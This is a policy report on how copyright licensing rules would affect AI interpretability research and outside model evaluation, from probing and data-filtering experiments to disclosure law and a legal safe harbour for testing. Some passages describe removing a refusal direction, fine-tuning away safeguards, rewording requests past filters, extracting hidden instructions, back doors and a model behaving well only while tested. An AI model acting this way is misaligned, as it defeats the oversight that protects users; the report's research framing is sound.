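Interpretability researchers would lose the least when they study a finished model, and the most when they study how its training text made it behave as it does. The main methods require different things from the developer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys most of them.

| Method | Typical question | What the researcher needs |
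|---|---|---|
| Probing, steering and activation patching | Where does the model hold a piece of information, and does it use it? | Weights and some example sentences |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which concepts does the model represent? | Weights and a large body of text from any source |
| Studies of how abilities form | When in training did an ability appear? | Checkpoints, and often the training data |
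| Memorisation studies and influence functions | Which training documents shaped an answer? | Weights, the training data and sometimes checkpoints |
| Data-filtering experiments | Would the model behave differently without certain documents? | Training data, code and enough computing to retrain |

### Methods that need the weights

As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which anyone with the weights can record. Researchers use a method called probing, in which they train a simple classifier to predict something from one layer's activations, such as whether the user's request is dangerous. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in that layer, but the model may not be using it.

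Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The researcher runs the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower, copies the activations from one layer, and inserts them into the same layer of the original run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that layer carries information that affects the answer.

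Steering changes behaviour by adding a chosen direction to the activations. To find a direction linked to refusing requests, researchers compare two averages:

refusal direction = average activation on refused prompts − average activation on answered prompts

Adding this direction makes the model refuse more often, and removing it makes it refuse less. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found on one model or task may fail on another, and that successful steering does not explain the whole mechanism. Researchers can write the prompts for all these methods themselves, so they don't need training text.

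Sparse autoencoders need a large amount of varied text. A single unit in a model often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Many of these features match a recognisable concept. Finding the rare features often takes activations from billions of tokens.

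This text doesn't have to be the model's own training data. Researchers could use an openly licensed collection such as the Common Pile for free, but it contains little news or everyday conversation, so they might miss features related to those.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

Weights alone do not show which documents taught a model to give a particular answer. Influence functions estimate how the model's error on that answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more:

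influence = −(gradient of the answer's error) × (inverse of the Hessian) × (gradient of the document's error)

A gradient describes how an error changes as the weights change. The Hessian describes how the total training error curves around the final weights. A negative result means that the document helped the model produce the answer.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it. A common approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it stores about 34 million numbers instead of 281 trillion. Another method, TracIn, avoids the Hessian by comparing the two gradients at several checkpoints, which also shows when in training a document had the most effect.

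All of these methods calculate a gradient for each document studied, so the researcher needs the document itself. Barez and colleagues report that the methods' approximation errors build up over a training run and that results vary between runs.

*OLMoTrace*, by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), takes a simpler approach that works on far more text. It searches a model's entire training data for exact matches to the model's output. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US nonprofit, built it for its fully open OLMo models. The training data for the largest, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, contains 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens), about ten times as much as the filtered Common Pile.

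The system is fast because Ai2 has sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so searching the data is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The system finds the longest passages in the model's answer that match the training data and keeps the most unusual ones, about one for every 20 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely their wording matches the whole conversation.

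Liu and colleagues tested the system on 98 conversations. The answers averaged 458 tokens, and tracing one took 4.46 seconds on a machine without GPUs. A language model rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, giving the top document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. In one case, OLMo correctly solved a math competition problem, and the system found one step of the calculation, word for word, in the model's later training data. A researcher who had only the weights might have taken that step as evidence of reasoning.

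An exact match does not prove that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. Searching for exact matches also misses cases where the model combines several sources or learns from a text without repeating its words.

A licensing rule could affect such a tool even if the model's developer had paid for the training data. The tool has to keep a complete copy of the text, and it shows users 80 tokens around each match, or 500 on request. A licence that covers only training might allow neither. Elsevier's text-mining terms, for example, limited quotations to 200 characters, which is shorter than a typical 80-token extract.

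However, the tool offers a way to study restricted text. Liu and colleagues say it can work for any model whose provider has the full training data, so a company could let outsiders search its data without giving them copies. Outsiders could then look for memorised passages, but the company would have to run any influence calculations for them.

### Watching a model learn

Some researchers compare checkpoints to find out when an ability appears. When a model has to continue the sequence A B C A B, for example, a mechanism called an induction head finds the earlier A B and predicts C, which followed it. In a study that Barez and colleagues describe, these mechanisms formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and at the same time the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text.

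That timing suggests that the mechanism produced the ability, but does not prove it. The researchers then changed the models' design to help the mechanism form and retrained them. One-layer models gained the ability, which they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. A finished model contains the mechanism but no record of how it arose, so this result required both checkpoints and retraining.

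EleutherAI's Pythia, released in 2023, made such studies possible for many outsiders. It is a set of models of different sizes, all trained on the Pile, with checkpoints saved during training. Researchers can still see when an ability appeared, but it is harder to connect that moment to particular documents now that the Pile is offline. Pythia is also old, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* notes that even the largest Pythia model does little better than chance on MMLU.

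On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro as a modern successor. It has five models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and includes their training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. A trend fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest one's benchmark score to within 0.3 points, which suggests that researchers can use experiments on small models to predict results on larger ones. However, the benchmark measured general ability, and a harmful behaviour might not follow such a smooth trend.

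Here too, licensed text would cost far more than computing. The main training stage of the smallest Olmicro model took about a day on eight chips, which would cost roughly $1,000 at an illustrative rent of $5 per chip per hour. Licensing its 423 billion tokens at Reddit's average price would cost about $21 million a year.

Most users of Olmicro will never need to repeat its training, because Ai2 has published the results. If Ai2 had to pay for licences, it might release fewer models, which would affect everyone who studies its checkpoints.

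### Removing dangerous biology from the training data

The most direct way to find out how a group of documents affects a model is to train one model with them and another without them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text about dangerous biology. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

One team wanted to make open-weight models harder to misuse. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, for instance by teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. But anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it a little further), which typically removes such safeguards within a few hundred steps. The team asked whether a safeguard would last longer if the model had never learned the dangerous material.

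The team first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents about risky biology. A filter then removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The team also tried a milder version for the final phase of training, in which a classifier checked the removed documents and restored those it judged harmless. This reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

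Next they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, using the same design as one of the Pythia models. They repeated some of the remaining text for the models trained on filtered data, so that every model trained on the same amount.

The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. That left 868 questions. They also wrote a harder version, in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

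On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general abilities showed no clear decline. The team then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with existing safeguards.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts how a finished model processes dangerous topics. Circuit breaking soon failed even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge.

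Filtering did not protect against every attack. When the team gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model could use it. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. The test also measured factual knowledge, which is only a small part of what someone would need to make a weapon. Filtering may not work for other kinds of harm. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because producing rude text does not depend on particular facts the way virology does.

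The team could not have done any of this with weights alone, because it needed a large body of text that it could alter and models that differed only in their training data. At Reddit's average price, 550 billion tokens would cost about $27 million a year. The computing was far more manageable, since training each model took roughly half as much computing as the first Comma model, or about a week on 100 chips.

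An opt-in rule would not necessarily stop such experiments, because a team could repeat this design on the Common Pile. But the team would learn less about how filtering works on ordinary web pages, which most developers use.

The team published its code, its models and the original mix of text, but withheld the filtered data as a precaution. To check the result, another group has to run the filter on the same mix, which requires lawful access to all of it. The UK's research exception might have let a British university train these models, but not publish the mix.

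Researchers who have only weights also benefit from this work, because they can compare the internal activity of the filtered and unfiltered models. Without such a pair, they often have to guess. Barez and colleagues note that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are also unusually hard to fine-tune, and that OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it trained them. Outsiders can measure this resistance but can't tell which part of the training caused it.

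### Who supplies the models?

Interpretability research on models that are already public is largely safe from licensing rules. Most of its methods need only weights, and thousands of people have copies that no developer can recall. But safety researchers also need new models, since an old one may lack the abilities they are worried about.

Anyone who can run a large open-weight model can currently study abilities close to the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranks models by a general index of ability as of 1 September, with closed models in the top four places and open-weight models in the next four. It also cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average.

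Fully open models are much rarer. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for certain information about a model's training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included that information.

The table lists some of the main suppliers. A developer's home country is only a guide to which country's law applies, because the developer may train in another country.

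| Developer | What it releases | Home country | Position on training there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 (Olmo, Olmicro) | Weights, data, code and checkpoints | United States | Fair use, still in dispute |
| EleutherAI (Pythia, Comma) | Weights, code and checkpoints, with data where it can | United States | Fair use, still in dispute; Comma uses only open text |
| The Apertus team | Weights, data and code | Switzerland | Swiss law; the team also respects opt-outs |
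| OpenAI (gpt-oss), Meta (Llama) | Weights | United States | Fair use, still in dispute |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) | Weights | China | General AI rules that say little about copyright |

*Who Owns the Knowledge?* (Kochetkov, 2025) describes the rules in China. The country's 2023 measures on generative AI make providers responsible for what their public services produce. A government plan from July 2025 calls for the lawful use of training data but does not discuss copyright in detail.

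A licensing rule could reduce open-weight releases because a developer that gives its weights away would face problems that a company selling access to a closed model does not. The developer has no direct income from the weights to cover the fees. It also cannot count how often people use the model, so it could not pay a publisher per use. And a publisher may refuse to license text for a model that anyone can download and alter.

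Companies have other reasons to release weights, such as attracting developers to their products, so a modest flat fee might not stop them. Licensing rules pose a greater risk to fully open developers, which also share their training data. Ai2 presents full traceability to the training data as a central feature of *Olmo 3*, a model family it released in November 2025. If a licence forbade sharing the text, Ai2 could still publish the weights, but outsiders could no longer trace the model's answers as they do now.

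### A Chinese model in a British laboratory

Rules in one country have little effect on models trained in another unless they also cover imported models, as the EU's already do. According to Kochetkov, any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for respecting opt-outs and publish a summary of its training data, wherever it trained the model.

The strictest option that the UK government considered but did not adopt would go further, by requiring licences even for models trained abroad.

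Under the High Court's ruling in the Getty case, a university laboratory in London can probably lawfully download a Chinese open-weight model and search it for a back door, meaning harmful behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers. In March, however, the government described that judgment as subject to appeal.

Under the strict option, the laboratory's position would depend on how Parliament wrote the law. The government suggested two ways, which would affect the laboratory very differently.

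One option is to change the law on importing infringing copies. The person who downloads the weights would then probably count as the importer. Under existing UK law, importing an infringing copy for anything other than private and domestic use is an infringement if the importer has reason to believe that the copy infringes. A laboratory that knew the developer had trained on unlicensed web pages would find it hard to deny having such a reason. It might be liable even though it had copied none of the training text, and the UK's research exception, which covers copying works for analysis, might not protect it.

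The other option is to regulate access to the UK market, as the EU does. The duty would fall on whoever offers the model in the UK. The laboratory could still use the model without breaking any rule, but the Chinese developer might block British downloads, and websites that host models might remove it to be safe. The government expects developers to withdraw a model if complying costs more than the UK market is worth to them. If a model earns nothing in the UK, almost any licensing cost would be too high.

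The same developer might keep offering British customers the model as a paid service, if that income covered the licences. The laboratory could then send the model questions but could not examine its activations. Finding a back door this way is much harder, because the researchers would have to guess the secret phrase.

The laboratory might be able to rent computers abroad, run the model there and bring back only the results. This would suit a well-funded university with good lawyers better than an individual. Parliament could avoid the problem by exempting downloads for research, as long as it also protected the websites that supply them.

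The strict option would also bring researchers some benefit, because developers would have to publish the type and size of their training data, the public datasets they used, and the names of their crawlers. Interpretability researchers could use this summary to choose better text for their experiments, or to judge whether a model had probably been trained on a particular dataset. But it would not be enough to trace a model's answer to a specific document.

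### Can published weights be infringing copies?

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich court took the view that memorised lyrics are copies inside the model. This could create a similar obstacle without any new law. If a court applies the same view to an open-weight model, everyone who downloads the weights also copies the lyrics.

The same court went further in July 2026, in a case that the collecting society GEMA brought against Suno, a US company whose AI generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found Suno had infringed copyright in six sample compositions by copying them for training in the United States, by storing them in the model in Germany, by offering the model to the public, and through the songs the model produced. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which still counts as a copy of a song although it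 loses some detail. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages.

The German court ruled on Suno's training in the US. It spent 30 pages on American fair use and concluded that Suno's copying did not qualify, partly because Suno had evaded YouTube's download restrictions. A developer therefore cannot assume that a German court will leave the legality of its American training to American judges.

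For open-weight models, the finding about offering the model is probably more serious. Suno can add filters to its service or switch off a version that reproduces a song. A developer that has published its weights can't do either to copies that other people hold. Websites that distribute models would face the same claim, and they may be easier to sue than a developer in China.

These rulings do not make every open-weight model unlawful in Germany. They come from a court of first instance, and a rights holder still has to show that a model can reproduce the work, when models do not memorise most of their training data. Under the Getty ruling, a laboratory in England may be free to download weights that would be legally risky to store in Germany.

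Developers could lower the risk by preventing memorisation, but this is harder than deleting the works of anyone who complains. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorise more of the personal information that remained. If the same is true of songs, removing one publisher's catalogue could make a model more likely to reproduce another's.

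Researchers can find this out only by retraining models and checking what each version has memorised, which requires the training text. Their results can also become evidence in court. In the Suno case, the court heard academic research showing that people can extract training data from models. A developer that fears such claims has a reason to withhold its weights from the researchers best able to test those claims.

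## What would outside evaluators gain and lose?

Outside evaluators mostly test how a model behaves, which requires access to the model but no licence for its training data. A licensing rule would leave most of this work unchanged. It would have more effect on the few tests that compare a model with its training text, and on what developers have to disclose about that text.

### Who can test a model in late 2026?

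Evaluators with ordinary customer access can test any model on sale, but only with the developer's filters on and under the developer's terms of use, and they lose access if the developer suspends their accounts. They cannot test models that the developer keeps for its own staff or a few chosen partners. This gap is serious because developers have the most reason to hold back the models whose abilities worry them most.

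Auditors under contract may see more. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes independent audits. Each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their safety controls in place, so auditors may start before those standards are in place.

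Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independent. An auditor could approve controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from strict qualification rules, but the accord does lack these definitions. An auditor can also check whether safety controls work without seeing any training data, so these audits may not reveal what the models learned from.

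Governments have their own access to models. According to PPC Land, a US order of June 2026 provides for a 30-day government review of powerful models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Fortune (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks, or to judge compliance with the AI Act when the developer's documents are not enough. It can compel the developer to give access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It is less clear how far this power extends to models the developer has not put on the EU market.

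Licensing would affect these arrangements mainly if its cost led a developer to withdraw a model from a country or never release it. Customers would then lose access, but an auditor hired by the developer could continue working.

### Which tests depend on the training data?

Evaluators often need to know whether a model saw the test questions during training, a problem called contamination. A model that has memorised the answers gets a higher score than its ability deserves:

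measured score = (leaked share × score on leaked questions) + (remaining share × score on new questions)

If 30% of a biology test has leaked, and a model answers all of those questions but only 40% of the others, it scores 58%. An evaluator who did not know about the leak would overestimate how dangerous the model was. Contamination can also hide a danger, because a model that has read about a published honesty test may recognise the test and behave well only while taking it.

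Anyone who holds a model's training data can search it for test questions, while outsiders have to look for signs in the model's answers that it was trained on them. Some test makers help by adding a unique string of characters to their files. If a model can recite the string, its training data probably included the test, but a model that cannot recite it may still have been trained on the questions.

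Measuring memorisation is also easier with the training data. The evaluator gives the model the beginnings of randomly sampled training passages and counts how many it completes word for word. Without the data, the evaluator can test only passages the model has probably seen, such as the openings of famous novels. This can prove that the model memorised something, but cannot show how much of its training data it memorised.

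Most training text leaves no such trace. One estimate is that a model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could memorise about 3 gigabytes, less than 0.2% of the 1.8 terabytes in the filtered Common Pile. An outside test that finds no sign of a document is therefore weak evidence that the developer left it out.

The hardest task is tracing a dangerous ability to its source. When an evaluator finds that a model can explain how to make a virus more infectious, the developer's best response depends on how the model learned this. If the knowledge came from a few hundred papers, the developer could remove them before training the next model, but that would achieve little if the model worked it out from ordinary textbooks. To find out which, an evaluator has to search the training data and perhaps retrain a model without the papers, as O'Brien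 and colleagues did.

### Did OpenAI train on paywalled books?

Outsiders can sometimes infer what a developer will not disclose. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. Anyone can read chapters one and four of each book for free, along with the first 1,500 characters of every other chapter. The rest is behind a paywall.

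The researchers split the books into 13,962 paragraphs and turned them into a multiple-choice quiz. Each question showed one real paragraph with three paraphrases written by another company's model, and asked which was the original. They asked every question 24 times, once for each possible order of the options, in case a model favoured a particular position.

A model might pick the original because it has seen the book, or because it is good at telling human writing from a machine's. The researchers therefore compared books published before the model's training data ended with books published afterwards, which it should not have seen. They summarised the comparison with a measure called AUROC:

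AUROC = pairs in which the older book scores higher ÷ all pairs of one older and one newer book

A score of 0.5 means that the model does no better on older books than on newer ones. The study tested GPT-4o on 19 older books and 5 newer ones, which makes 95 pairs of an older and a newer book. GPT-4o scored 0.82, so it did better on the older book in about 78 of those pairs.

| Model | Training data ends | AUROC on paywalled text | Correct answers on newer books |
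|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 0.54 | 31% |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | 0.56 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.82 | 78% |

GPT-4o therefore seems to recognise many of the paywalled books, while the other two models show almost no sign of recognising them. GPT-4o scored only 0.64 on the free previews, but Rosenblat and colleagues put little weight on the gap between this and its paywalled score, because previews are written in a different style from the rest of a book.

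The result for GPT-4o is uncertain because the test included only five newer books, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. The researchers also found that two books they had treated as unseen were contaminated, though this would more likely hide a difference than create one. GPT-4o Mini's low score may mean only that a smaller model remembers less. Recognizing a passage also does not show how the text reached OpenAI. All the books were in LibGen, a pirate library, but GPT-4o could also have learned passages from quotations on other websites or from text that users pasted into their questions.

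Tim O'Reilly, one of the authors, is chief executive of the publisher, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work. He and his co-authors disclose both facts, have published their code and scores, and call their findings preliminary.

The method also gets weaker as models improve. GPT-4o picked the original paragraph 78% of the time even when it came from books the model should not have seen. Once that figure passes about 96%, a single paragraph can no longer show whether a model has seen it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the test may already be much less useful on the strongest current models.

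Licensing would add little to the cost of such a study. GPT-4o was asked about 263,000 quiz questions, or roughly 160 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per million tokens, this would cost about $400, and most research groups could still afford it if licence fees doubled the price. A price rise would matter more for tests that run a model for hours on a long task, which cost far more.

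### What would disclosure rules tell an evaluator?

Licensing proposals often include a duty to disclose training data, because owners cannot ask for payment if they don't know who used their work. Evaluators could use the same information. For example, if OpenAI had published a list of its sources, nobody would have needed a quiz to find out whether it included O'Reilly's books. However, existing and proposed rules differ in how much disclosure they require.

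| Rule | What the developer discloses | What an evaluator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary, in force | Broad size of the data, large public datasets, crawler names, and the web domains that supplied the most text | Whether a well-known dataset or website was a source |
| California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026 | A general description of the datasets, including their sources or owners, when they were collected, and whether the developer bought or licensed any | Roughly what kinds of text the model saw, and from which years |
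| California's AB 412, a bill introduced in 2025 | The copyrighted works it knows it used, in answer to an owner who asks | Whether one particular work was in the data, if the evaluator owns it |
| The UK's option 1, not adopted | Type and size of the data, public datasets and crawler names | About as much as from the EU summary |

The EU summary follows a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers must name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by the amount of text, though small companies can name fewer. Developers report the size of their text data as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

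A training-data summary that names only sources is too coarse for most contamination checks. Many test makers publish their questions on GitHub, a site that hosts millions of software projects, and a summary that names GitHub does not show whether the developer collected the file with the questions. The summary is more useful for confirming that test questions were in the training data than for ruling it out. If it lists a public dataset, an evaluator can download that dataset and search it for the questions.

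The template also requires less detail about licensed data than about scraped data. A developer has to name a large website it scraped, but if it licenses a publisher's archive, it only has to state that it has commercial licences and what kind of material they cover. A rule that moved developers from scraping to licensing could therefore make the EU summary less informative, unless legislators also required developers to name their suppliers.

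The Commission can ask developers for information that the public doesn't see, including how they obtained and selected their data. Evaluators appointed by the Commission might therefore learn much more than other evaluators, but might not be free to publish what they learn.

AB 412 would require the most precise answers from developers, but only to copyright owners and only about works registered with the U.S. Copyright Office. This might still help evaluators who write their own test questions, because they usually own the copyright in them. They could register a test and ask each developer whether its training data included the test. California's Assembly passed the bill in 2025, but it stalled in the state Senate.

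British evaluators are unlikely to get a disclosure law soon. Most respondents to the government's consultation wanted developers to disclose their sources, while technology companies preferred general, industry-led commitments. The government now plans to develop best practice with industry and watch how other countries' rules work before deciding whether to legislate.

### Can developers list every work?

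Developers object that they cannot list the individual works they train on. Web pages do not reliably show who owns each item on them, and the US copyright register is mainly a catalogue of titles and names, so developers cannot search it for a matching paragraph. Even Rosenblat and colleagues, who want more disclosure, call it unrealistic to expect smaller companies to identify the source of every training input without purpose-built tools and standards. They suggest that small firms could train on a collection that others have already checked, such as Common Corpus.

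The objection is strong against a list of owners but weaker against a list of sources. A crawler fetches each page by its address, so a developer that keeps its crawl records can list the addresses. Builders of open datasets already publish this kind of information.

To check for contamination, evaluators need to know whether a particular passage is in the training data. They rarely need to know who owns it. A developer could offer a search service like the one Ai2 runs for its OLMo models, and could return only "yes" or "no" to keep the text private. This would be expensive for a small company, though probably cheaper than finding every owner. A disclosure law written only for rights holders might require a list of owners but no search service, so the money spent on compliance would do little for evaluators.

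### What could evaluators lose?

Data contracts could stop a developer from showing its training data to an auditor. If a publisher licenses its archive only for training, an auditor might need the publisher's consent to search it for leaked test questions, and a developer with fifty suppliers might have to ask all fifty. Developers could negotiate for the right to give auditors access, but they have little reason to pay extra for it.

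Because many of these contracts are secret, an evaluator also may not find out that a model learned medicine from a particular licensed collection.

Evaluators also copy protected works to build their tests. MMLU, the exam benchmark used to compare the Comma models, contains questions that students gathered from free websites, including practice exams. Rosenblat and colleagues withheld most of their test text because of copyright, so another team would have to obtain the same books to repeat the quiz. Keeping a test private does make its questions less likely to end up in the next model's training data.

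Whether a licensing rule would cover such tests depends on its wording. A rule about training would not normally apply to someone who only questions a finished model, but a rule about using works to develop AI systems could, because developers test their models throughout development. Under either rule, evaluators would need a licence if they trained their own models on protected text. Many use a small model to grade thousands of answers automatically, and some train it for that purpose.

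If licensing costs drove out some smaller developers, evaluators would have fewer models to compare, and their results would be harder to interpret. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini differ in size and perhaps in training data, so the O'Reilly study could not establish which difference explained their scores. Models from other developers, with other combinations of size and data, help separate such causes. With fewer developers, auditors would also have fewer possible clients and might be slower to criticise one they could not replace.

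### Would a legal safe harbour help?

A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects people from punishment if they follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by a group of academics, proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith and report problems responsibly. Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have some legal protection of this kind. The Hacking Policy Council (HPC) campaigns for laws that protect security research. In a letter to the U.S. Copyright Office, HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued that people who test AI models for bias and other harms lack the same protection, and that many had signed an open letter calling for it.

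They wanted an exemption from section 1201, the US ban on breaking digital locks. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against it, mainly because the office did not think that the ban applied to most of this research. It considered three kinds of barrier:

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why the office thought section 1201 did not apply |
|---|---|---|
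| User accounts | Opening a new account after a ban | The researcher still logs in with a valid password |
| Limits on how fast users can send questions | Adding delays, or changing the internet address they connect from | Delays keep within the limit, and the limits do not lock anyone out of the model |
| Safeguards against harmful answers | Wording a request so that the model answers it, or training the model further | The model processes the request like any other, and countless other requests pass the same safeguards |

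The office also found no evidence that fear of section 1201 had stopped any project. One group had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts to get past the safeguards led to suspended accounts. The office accepted that this had limited the research, but attributed the limit to Baidu's control over its own service. It added that an exemption might do harm by implying that similar research without an exemption was illegal.

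The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, disagreed in part. It agreed about accounts and speed limits, but argued that a researcher who tricks a model into revealing its hidden instructions does break a digital lock, because the developer trained the model to keep them secret. It supported an exemption and gave more weight to researchers' statements that the law deterred them.

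The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the outcome a partial win because the office had confirmed that common testing methods probably do not violate section 1201. The office's view is useful to an evaluator who wants legal advice, but it does not bind a court, and a company can still close the evaluator's account or sue over its terms of use.

Researchers who test for memorisation have particular reason to worry. The office's report describes a researcher who showed that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce scenes from films. Midjourney banned him and changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who try to violate intellectual property rights. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and the company banned those too. OpenAI has accused *The New York Times* of hacking its models to obtain copies of articles for its lawsuit. The results of such tests can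 be used as evidence against companies, so a licence that covered memorised text would give them less reason to discourage the tests.

The U.S. Copyright Office is now considering exemptions for 2027 to 2030. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) lists ten classes of new or expanded exemptions, with comments due between December 2026 and March 2027. The office intends to renew every existing exemption covered by a renewal petition except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine again. The petition period closed in August 2026, so evaluators who want an exemption that nobody has proposed will have to wait for the next round.

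## Which licensing rules would keep research open?

Research would stay most open under a rule that lets anyone train on works they can lawfully read, charges developers only when a model earns money, and lets researchers share their training data with people who want to check it. The US, the EU, the UK and Japan all lack this combination. India has proposed the permission to train and the charge on revenue, but not a clear right to share training data.

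The table compares how six designs would affect a small lab that wants to train a model and publish its work. Several are only proposals, so some answers depend on terms that nobody has written yet.

| Design | What the lab pays | Contracts it signs | May it share the dataset? | May it release weights? | Do creators get money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated opt-in | Whatever each owner charges | One per owner | Only if every owner agrees | Only if every owner agrees | Yes, mainly owners of large collections |
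| Voluntary collective licence | Each collecting body's fee | One per body, plus one for each owner outside them | If the terms allow | If the terms allow | Yes, the bodies' members |
| Statutory licence with a regulated fee | A set fee | One | If the law allows | If the law allows | Yes |
| Fallback licence where bargaining fails | A set fee for some works, negotiated prices for the rest | One, plus one for each owner outside the scheme | If the terms allow | If the terms allow | Yes |
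| Levy on commercial revenue | Nothing until it earns money | None, or one registration | If the law allows | Yes, but the law must settle who pays when others use them | Yes, unless the money goes to shared institutions |
| Research exception | Nothing | None | Rarely in full | Usually, if the model has not memorised works | Not for research |

Under any of these designs, the lab may still have to pay for a subscription before it can read the works.

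Every design is weakest on dataset sharing, but a legislature could add a right to share to any of them. A narrow version could follow German law and cover sharing only for joint research and checking results. That would let one lab repeat another's experiment, but would not allow public datasets like the Pile.

### Fewer contracts

Some collecting bodies already sell AI licences that cover many copyright owners at once. Peukert lists the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany. But a licence written for businesses may not suit a lab that publishes its models. The American licence is for "internal AI systems", according to an industry page cited in *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from DPIIT, the Indian government department that oversees copyright.

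A voluntary licence also doesn't cover owners who haven't joined. Some countries solve this for broadcasting with extended collective licensing, in which the law applies a licensing body's terms to non-members unless they opt out. The U.S. Copyright Office has suggested considering this for AI training if ordinary licensing falls short. DPIIT worries that a body with so much control could demand a high fee, which large developers could pay but newcomers could not.

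A statutory licence removes that bargaining power. In Peukert's version, a public authority or collecting body gives every qualified developer the same blanket licence to train on copyrighted web material. A separate body sets the fee and reviews it periodically. The lab would need only one licence, if "qualified" included universities, nonprofits and individuals.

A fallback licence intervenes less. One version would cover only material that is useful for training, likely to disappear from the open web unless someone pays, and too scattered to license owner by owner. A specialist forum run by volunteers might qualify, which would let the lab license its posts cheaply. The lab would still have to bargain with a large newspaper, which would not qualify because it can negotiate for itself. Owners could leave the scheme and make their own deals.

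In ProMarket, García proposes that exclusive deals should trigger compulsory licensing instead. An owner could sell one AI company exclusive access for a limited time, perhaps six months, after which anyone could license the material on statutory terms. These terms would be set somewhat worse than a fair private deal, to encourage the two sides to negotiate. An owner who avoided exclusive deals would never face the compulsory licence.

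This licence would help a small lab less than it seems. García describes OpenAI's agreements with Reddit and News Corp as exclusive, but Reddit and News Corp have also sold to OpenAI's rivals. If large owners already sell to several buyers, the licence would seldom apply, and price would still be the lab's problem.

### What the fee depends on

A regulated fee can be as unaffordable as a negotiated one if regulators base it on the wrong measure. The table applies four illustrative fees to a large developer and to the university project with $1 million. The large developer spends $40 billion a year on computing, earns $20 billion and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The university trains on 10 billion tokens and sells nothing.

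| Basis for the annual fee | Large developer | University project |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Reddit's average price per token | $750 million | $500,000 |
| 1% of spending | $400 million | $10,000 |
| 2% of revenue | $400 million | Nothing |

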